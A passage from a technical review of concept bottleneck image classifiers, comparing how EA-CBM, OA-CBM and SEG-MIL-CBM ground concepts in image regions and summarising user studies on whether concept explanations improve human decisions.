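- The *matching loss* compares the average features inside a region with the weights of every concept. The region of a red wing should match "red wing" best.
- The *grounding loss* pushes the map up inside the region and down outside it.
- The *perturbation loss* replaces the region with blurred content and noise, does the same to other parts of similar size, and rewards the model if the score falls more in the first case.

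The perturbation loss is needed because a map can peak on the wing while the wing patches carry information about the head, and only changing the photograph can reveal this.

On CUB, EA-CBM had the highest trustworthiness (98.4%) and label accuracy (86.0%) of all the models compared. In a single run without the three region losses, trustworthiness dropped to 17.8%, while label accuracy was 86.2%. Both versions have the same architecture, so supervision produced almost all of the grounding, with practically no loss of accuracy. When only 5% of the training images had concept labels and regions, trustworthiness was still about 85%.

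The high score is easier to reach because EA-CBM learns from the same kind of annotation that the test checks, and the large box allows small errors. The removal test is more demanding. Over the six datasets with annotated regions, removing the named region lowered its concept's score by an average of 0.20 to 3.26 standard deviations, depending on the dataset. Without the perturbation loss, the range was 0.10 to 0.84. Removing other regions lowered the score by at most 0.21, with or without the loss. The perturbation loss hardly changed trustworthiness, which confirms that a well-placed map does not guarantee a score that responds to the part.

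EA-CBM's concept predictions on CUB are also much weaker than its maps. Their mean average precision, the ranking measure also used for OCB, was 32.1%. No other model did better, so noisy labels and rare attributes may partly explain the low score. Even when the map places the evidence for "red wing" on the wing, the wing may not be red.

### OA-CBM: part-attribute concepts and an object mask

Some concepts could fit more than one object in the same picture. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*, give the example of "head: streamlined front profile", which could describe a fish or a person. If an angler holds up a fish, the angler's head might raise the score and count as evidence about the fish. Their object-aware bottleneck, OA-CBM, aims for two properties:

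- *Semantic consistency* means that a concept lands on the part it describes, such as the head and not the body.
- *Object consistency* means that it lands on the object being classified, and not on another object or the background.

Neither term refers to agreement between explanations of similar photographs, which is what consistency meant for prototypes.

Every concept in OA-CBM pairs a part with an attribute. GPT-5 lists the visible parts of each object and then the features that distinguish each part. The rest of the model has four steps, described in Papernotes' *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*, an online summary of the paper:

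1. CLIP's image encoder outputs a vector for each patch, and the language model Llama 3 turns each concept into a vector. The cosine similarity between them gives a rough map for every concept, called a cost map.
2. *Cost aggregation* cleans up these maps. One network smooths each map using neighbouring positions, and another adjusts the maps of related concepts to each other.
3. A separate module compares the patches with the names of possible objects and outputs a mask *M* of the main object. The mask marks the object without naming its class.
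4. The model multiplies each cleaned map *C* by the mask and pools the result into one score:

score = pool(*C* × *M*)

A linear label head then predicts the class. For the fish and the angler, the map for "streamlined head" might have high values on both heads, but the mask should remove those on the angler's.

The grounding in OA-CBM is supervised. Steps 2 and 3 train on images with outlined parts, then stay fixed while the label head trains. The outlines come from two existing datasets, one covering 70 of CUB's 200 species and the other covering 158 ImageNet classes, of which Liu and colleagues use 40 for their tests. They added part descriptions written by GPT-5, had people check samples, and named the resulting datasets PartAttrCUB and PartAttrImageNet.

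The main test measures the overlap between a concept's predicted and true areas, as a share of their combined area. In its hardest form, the model gets neither the object's outline nor its class. Under those conditions, OA-CBM reached about 21% on the birds and 35.7% on PartAttrImageNet, averaged over classes seen and not seen in training. The best earlier methods reached 4.4% and 9.8%, according to Papernotes. The gain is large, but at 21% most of the combined area is still mismatched. The supplement to *Rounded or Streamlined Head?* lists 29.3% on the birds for DINOv3 with its own text encoder, so a newer backbone may help as much as the new modules.

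The object mask is far more accurate than the concept maps. Its overlap with the true outline was 72.1% on the birds and 83.1% on PartAttrImageNet, according to the slides for *Rounded or Streamlined Head?*. (The supplement gives 83.1% for the birds too. But two neighbouring figures in that row also repeat the ImageNet results, which suggests a copying error.)

These label accuracy results come from Papernotes, except the last row, which comes from the supplement. SALF-CBM uses CLIP to score concepts at each image position, and DOT-CBM matches patches with concepts.

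| Model | CUB | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| SALF-CBM | 73.1% | 86.4% |
| LaBo | 73.5% | 87.2% |
| DOT-CBM | 77.3% | 97.3% |
| OA-CBM, from the whole-image vector | 80.7% | 97.2% |
| OA-CBM, from the patches, 10 concepts per class | 63.3% | 96.2% |

OA-CBM's lead in the table comes from a version that scores concepts on CLIP's summary vector for the whole image, like an ordinary bottleneck. The version that predicts from local evidence reached 63.3% on CUB, more than 17 points lower, so neither version has both the leading accuracy and the local grounding on birds. On CIFAR-100, the difference is only one point, perhaps because seeing the whole object matters less when the classes look so different.

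The comparison with DOT-CBM depends on which reported figures are correct. Ramachandram quotes 85.4% for it on CUB, which would put it ahead of OA-CBM. On CIFAR-100, DOT-CBM's 97.3% is 12.5 points above the figure in *Concept-wise Attention for Fine-grained Concept Bottleneck Models*, and it isn't clear what difference in set-up would explain the gap.

An ablation separates the effects of the two modules more convincingly. Adding cost aggregation raised the patch version's accuracy on CUB from 33.8% to 63.2%, and its overlap on the birds from 1.3% to 6.6%. Adding the object mask as well raised the overlap to 20.8% but barely changed accuracy, which was 63.3%. The mask therefore improved grounding in a way that label accuracy alone would not have shown.

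### SEG-MIL-CBM: adding up evidence from segments

Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues (2025), in *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification*, divide the photograph before they score anything. Their model, SEG-MIL-CBM, relies on tools that other groups trained:

1. CLIP picks the concepts that best fit the photograph from a list written by a language model.
2. Grounding DINO draws boxes where it detects these concepts, and Segment Anything outlines the object or part in each box.
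3. A filter removes outlines that are very small or very large and merges those that mostly overlap.
4. The backbone processes each outlined segment as a separate image, and a linear layer scores all the concepts on it.
5. For every class, the label head turns a segment's concept scores into a segment score *g*, and an attention layer gives the segment a weight *α*. The weights for a class add up to 1.

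The total for a class is

total = *α*₁*g*₁ + *α*₂*g*₂ + …

"MIL" stands for multiple-instance learning, in which the model learns from a label for the whole set of segments, never from labels for individual segments. Suppose a photograph of a red-winged blackbird has three segments. The wing has a weight of 0.6 and a score of 5, the whole bird has a weight of 0.3 and a score of 2, and the reeds have a weight of 0.1 and a score of −1. The weighted total is 3.0 + 0.6 − 0.1 = 3.5. The explanation can include the wing's contribution of 3.0 and split it further among the wing's concepts.

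This design builds in a kind of locality that PF-CBM lacks. Since the backbone processes each segment separately, nothing outside the wing's outline can affect the concept scores of the wing segment. But a segment doesn't have to be a single part. If it covers the whole bird, its "red wing" score could still come from the tail.

With a ViT-B/16 backbone, SEG-MIL-CBM reached 77.4% accuracy on CUB and 85.3% on CIFAR-100. These scores are 3.6 and 1.1 points lower than those of a linear classifier without concepts, which reached 81.0% and 86.4%. On CIFAR-100, SEG-MIL-CBM was the most accurate bottleneck in the comparison, ahead of DN-CBM at 82.1%. On CUB, it was more accurate than SALF-CBM (76.2%) but less accurate than CDM (79.5%), a bottleneck without localisation.

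To check whether the highlighted segments matter, Eisenberg and colleagues kept only the most important segment of each bird photograph and erased the rest. The prediction stayed the same in 90.5% of cases, compared with 84.9% when they used CLIP's ratings to choose the segment and 68.2% when they chose it at random. The high figure for random segments suggests that many segments show enough of the bird to identify it. Erasing the five most important segments changed 22.2% of predictions, while erasing five random ones changed 6.9%.

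These tests cover only the choice of segments. Ranking the segments by attention alone gave nearly the same results. To test the concept names, Eisenberg and colleagues matched their written concepts to CUB's attributes and measured how well the explanations ranked the attributes that were present. The mean average precision was 18.4%, compared with 17.1% for a control that took its concept names from attention and 11.2% for random attributes. The concept scores therefore add a little correct information.

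Most of SEG-MIL-CBM's localisation also comes from the existing tools it uses. It scored 56.0% against CUB's part positions, compared with 4.4% for random pixels. Ranking the segments by CLIP's ratings alone scored almost the same, at 55.9%.

Segments did help when the background was misleading. Waterbirds is a dataset of CUB birds pasted onto land and water scenes, with most water birds on water in training. On the hardest combination of bird and background, SEG-MIL-CBM reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 65.1% for SALF-CBM. In a related set of runs, treating the whole photograph as one segment lowered accuracy from 71.3% to 68.7%, while dropping the loss that ties the concept scores to CLIP's ratings didn't lower it. The benefit came from dividing the image and didn't depend on the concepts being meaningful.

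### What each design enforces, and at what cost

The table compares the designs by their main results. The grounding figures come from different tests, so they can't be ranked against each other.

| Design | Source of the grounding | Part locations in training | CUB accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy | Grounding result on CUB | Effect on CUB accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoCBM, DINOv2 | Learned from concept labels | None | 87.4% | – | Trustworthiness 46.0% | 2.6 points below a standard bottleneck |
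| PF-CBM | Routing built in, location supervised | Part positions | 88.9% | – | Pointing accuracy 70.4% | 2.5 points above the version without part positions |
| EA-CBM | Supervised | Annotated regions | 86.0% | – | Trustworthiness 98.4% | About the same as without region losses |
| OA-CBM, from patches | Supervised | Part outlines | 63.3% | 96.2% | Concept overlap about 21% | 17.4 points below its whole-image version |
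| SEG-MIL-CBM | Segments built in, taken from pretrained tools | None of its own | 77.4% | 85.3% | Localisation 56.0% | 3.6 points below a linear classifier |

Supervision with part locations made the largest difference. When PF-CBM and EA-CBM were trained without part locations but with the same architecture, their grounding scores each fell by more than 60 points. A design can limit which information reaches a concept score, but it doesn't specify which part is the wing. Both models needed locations for only a small share of the training images, so annotation is less of an obstacle than it seems.

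Whether grounding lowers accuracy depends mainly on how much of the image's evidence the model has to give up. PF-CBM and EA-CBM still use patch features that contain information from the whole photograph, and they lost no accuracy. Models that restrict the evidence to a small area, such as the BagNet-33 model, lost a great deal. The grounding in PF-CBM and EA-CBM may therefore partly reflect where their attention lies rather than what their scores depend on. EA-CBM's removal test is some evidence against this for that model. Pointing accuracy can't settle the question for PF-CBM, but blurring the parts, as Saralajew and colleagues did for concept embeddings, would.

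OA-CBM's claims need the most outside confirmation, because Liu and colleagues wrote the part descriptions they used to train and test it. The part outlines are older than those descriptions, but another group with other descriptions might get different overlaps. Eisenberg and colleagues' check of concept names also relies on their own matching of phrases to CUB's attributes. The pointing and trustworthiness results for birds use the part positions that come with CUB, so other researchers can repeat them without new labels. No such check exists for CIFAR-100, and the accuracies of OA-CBM and SEG-MIL-CBM on it don't show whether their concepts are located on the right parts.

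## Do concept explanations help people decide?

Even a well-grounded concept score may not help the person reading it. Few experiments on concept-based classifiers have tested this by comparing the decisions people make with and without the explanations. The most direct test of concept bottlenecks is a 2026 study led by Alessandro Bogani and Nicola Debole, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* In its two tasks, 342 people sorted photographs from CUB-200-2011 into two sparrow species, and 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent.

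### Telling two sparrows apart

The two species were Le Conte's sparrow and the Savannah sparrow. The bottleneck used six concepts. Three counted as evidence for Le Conte's sparrow ("warm-coloured eyebrow", "warm-coloured chest" and "plain sides") and three for the Savannah sparrow ("crested head", "white throat" and "striped chest").

Participants saw three example photographs of each species, then classified ten new ones without feedback. The model was right on eight of the ten, so anyone who always followed it would have scored 80%. Each person worked under one of four conditions:

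- *No support*: only the photograph.
- *Label only*: the photograph and the species the model predicted.
- *Fixed concepts*: the predicted species and a display of which concepts the model had detected.
- *Changeable concepts*: the same display, but a click switched a concept on or off and updated the predicted species.

| Condition | Accuracy, all photographs | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
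| No support | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Fixed concepts | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Changeable concepts | 83% | 89% | 60% |

(The figures marked "about" follow from the other two columns, and rounding could put them off by four or five points.)

Both groups with concepts did significantly better than the group without support, and the label-only group did not. But neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group, so the overall results don't show that adding concepts to the label helps. The best group scored only three points higher than people would have scored by copying the model's answers.

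All three kinds of support helped when the model was right. When it was wrong, people with no support seem to have done best, and those with fixed concepts followed the wrong label about half the time. But each person saw only two photographs that the model got wrong, and none of the differences on those photographs was statistically significant.

People mostly used corrections as intended. They changed 33% of the concepts the model got wrong and 5% of those it got right. However, 30 of the 86 people who could change concepts never did, so the other 56 corrected about half of the wrong concepts. Participants chose the right species for 88% of the photographs on which they changed a concept and 79% of the others.

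Without the 30 people who changed nothing, the remaining 56 had an accuracy of 86%. This was higher than the label-only group's accuracy, but the difference was only just statistically significant. The 56 chose to use the feature, so they may simply have been more motivated. Bogani and colleagues reply that leaving out the same kind of participant brought no comparable gain in the email task. On photographs the model got wrong, the 56 scored 65%, still no better than the group without support.

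Two of the displayed names also differ from the CUB attributes they represent. Participants saw "crested head" where the model had learned "brown crown", and "eyebrow" where it had learned an attribute of the nape. Someone who checked the bird for a crest was therefore checking a different feature from the one the model scored.

Another problem was that 196 of the 551 people recruited for the bird task failed an attention check, 130 of them in the group without support. To fill the groups, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400, but the results were the same for those 400 alone.

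In a separate pilot with 14 people, run to check the difficulty of the task, accuracy was 73% without support and 82% with the label only. The main result for label-only support is the 79% in the table.

### The email task gave a different pattern

The concepts for emails were cues such as "time pressure" and "operational tone", which are harder to judge than whether a bird has a striped chest. Two of the researchers labelled the concepts independently and agreed on 74% of the judgments for emails and 90% of those for birds.

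Participants scored 76% without support, 81% with the label only, and 83% with either kind of concept display. All three kinds of support improved scores significantly, and they did not differ significantly from each other. When the model was wrong, people with fixed concepts scored significantly higher than those with only the label (68% versus 55%). So concepts helped people avoid repeating the model's mistakes on emails, but apparently not on birds. Correcting concepts made no difference to accuracy, which was 82% on emails where people changed a concept and 83% on the rest.

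Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept bottlenecks help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to identify and people actively use the corrections. This fits their results, but the two tasks differed in familiarity, kind of concept and model, so their effects can't be separated. Choosing between two species using six concepts is also far simpler than the usual benchmark of 200 species and 112 concepts.

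### Can people tell when a prototype network is wrong?

Five years earlier, *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested other kinds of visual explanation on nearly 1,000 online workers, with 50 in each experiment. It showed the birds without species names so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge.

In the first task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet's explanations, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions and 53.6% of the incorrect ones. On an even mix of the two, they would have been right about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Explanations tended to make even wrong predictions convincing, which Kim and colleagues call confirmation bias.

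In the second task, people saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought was correct. They chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. With Grad-CAM heatmaps from an ordinary network, they were correct 71.2% of the time. In all these trials, the model had classified the photograph correctly. When the ordinary network had misclassified the photograph, people's accuracy with heatmaps fell to 26.4%. Kim and colleagues did not test the prototype networks on misclassified photographs in this task.

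Participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the matching part of the bird. Their ratings did not correlate significantly with ProtoPNet's similarity scores, so a match that adds a lot to a species' total score may not look convincing to a person.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that HIVE hid the similarity scores and asked for finer ratings than people can give reliably. Kim and colleagues had simplified the explanations because pilot participants found them too complex. HIVE's results therefore apply to a simplified version of ProtoPNet's explanation, though the full version might have been harder to use. In a later test, people chose between explanations for the model's two leading species. *EPIC* (2025) lists their accuracy with ProtoPNet on CUB as 51.5%, no better than guessing.

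HIVE also asked how much accuracy people would give up for an explanation. For low-risk uses such as identifying birds, participants on average wanted a model without explanations to be at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would switch to it. For high-risk uses such as self-driving cars, they wanted at least 10.9 points. Koh and colleagues' joint bottleneck lost 2.4 points on CUB, which would be acceptable by that standard. But the question was hypothetical, and the explanations had often failed to help the people who answered it.

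### How many concepts can people use?

The sparrow study used only six concepts because of an earlier experiment. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues showed 125 people photographs of scenes such as bedrooms. Three groups marked which concepts from a list were present, and a program used their answers to score four possible scenes. A fourth group saw ten example photographs for each scene instead.

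| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Present concepts that people recognised | Model's prediction identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

People took more time with longer lists of concepts and missed more of the concepts, but were no better at identifying the model's prediction. Concepts also had little advantage over examples, which took less time.

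Participants then chose how long an explanation should be, knowing that longer lists accounted for more of the model's predictions. Of these participants, 82% chose lists of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using fewer than 32 concepts. The standard bird bottleneck has 112 concepts, and LaBo has 10,000. Checking 112 concepts at the pace of the 32-concept group would take more than two and a half minutes per photograph.

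A bottleneck like VLG-CBM uses only about five concepts per class, so people would have a shorter list to read. The participants were online workers who knew little about machine learning, and a developer looking for faults might accept a longer list.

### Corrections by real people

The large gains from corrections reported in earlier sections came from simulated users. Koh and colleagues called their bird results optimistic, partly because simulated users never make mistakes. They wanted human studies to follow, but *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) still tests corrections by inserting the recorded concept values.

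A real person has to find the wrong concept before correcting it, and may be unsure of the right value or unable to see the part. If the tail is hidden, even an expert can only guess its shape from the rest of the bird. The simulation still takes the tail shape from the class-level label, unless it skips hidden parts.

*Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (Collins, Raman and colleagues, 2023) recorded how uncertain people were when 89 participants described two CUB photographs each. For each of the 28 concept groups, participants could divide their confidence among several options, for instance 70% for a dagger-shaped beak and 30% for a pointed one. Concept bottleneck and embedding models had misclassified about half of the photographs. Compared with the typical values for each species, people were too confident in the options they thought likely and gave too little probability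 to unlikely ones.

Collins and colleagues then fed these answers into concept embedding models, which handled them poorly. Some corrections changed the predicted species from wrong to right, and others from right to wrong. Training the models on uncertain labels only partly solved the problem. The participants never saw the models' scores, so the experiment tests the quality of human answers but not how people choose what to correct.

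*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) had twelve doctors and trainees with expertise in dermatology diagnose ten skin images each, with help from a concept bottleneck model that was right on seven of them. Participants could correct the model by changing its concept values with sliders. Seven participants did so, making 93 changes, but only 14 altered the model's diagnosis. Nearly half of the changes were not clear corrections. People set in-between values or moved the same slider repeatedly, apparently to see how the model would respond, which simulated users never do.

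The participants' changes mostly made the concept values more accurate but did not improve the model's diagnoses. Furby and colleagues suggest that the experts and the model weighted the concepts differently. A doctor may correct the feature that matters most medically, while the label head depends on another. Participants who made changes were themselves 78.6% accurate, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't, but twelve people are too few to detect a modest effect.

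In a second experiment, 104 people played Blackjack with advice from a bottleneck. Seeing the concepts as well as the advice raised the share of good moves from 84.6% to 91.0% with an accurate model and from 78.1% to 81.4% with a less accurate one. Letting people correct the concepts did not significantly increase this share further. Corrections improved only the advice of the less accurate model, which had more mistakes to fix.

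Bogani and colleagues point out that each Blackjack group had only 13 people and that sliders are confusing for concepts that are either present or absent. Their own participants clicked concepts on or off, which may partly explain why corrections worked better with the sparrows.

Bird identification is also an odd task for testing whether concept explanations have practical benefits. *Measuring What Matters* found that 72 of 123 papers on concept bottlenecks since 2020 used CUB, and lists it among the datasets where correcting a concept has no clear practical purpose.

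### Which models have people tested?

Standard concept bottlenecks have the strongest evidence, because researchers measured the decisions people made with them. For concept embeddings, people supplied corrections but never used the model. For ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, people used simplified explanations to judge predictions.

Most other tests measured whether the concepts made sense, not whether they improved a decision. People rated LaBo's phrases and BotCL's highlighted regions, and in a test in *Personalized Interpretability*, 18 people looked for inconsistent bird prototypes and split them. *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks* (2025) instead had users repair a model by finding and removing the 27 prototypes, out of 1,509, that matched misleading patches added to the training photographs.

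Tests with people are rare in medicine too. *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026), a survey of prototype models for medical images, found only two such tests, one with just two participants. In the other, ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's prediction, and finally with both the prediction and its explanation. This design separates the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction.

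Neither these studies nor the earlier user studies that Bogani and colleagues review tested the Concept Transformer, the Concept-Centric Transformer or OCB. In the closest test, people judged the concepts from SpLiCE, the method that supplies OCB's concept scores, to be informative. It is therefore still unclear whether explanations built from separate objects lead to better decisions than an ordinary list of concepts.
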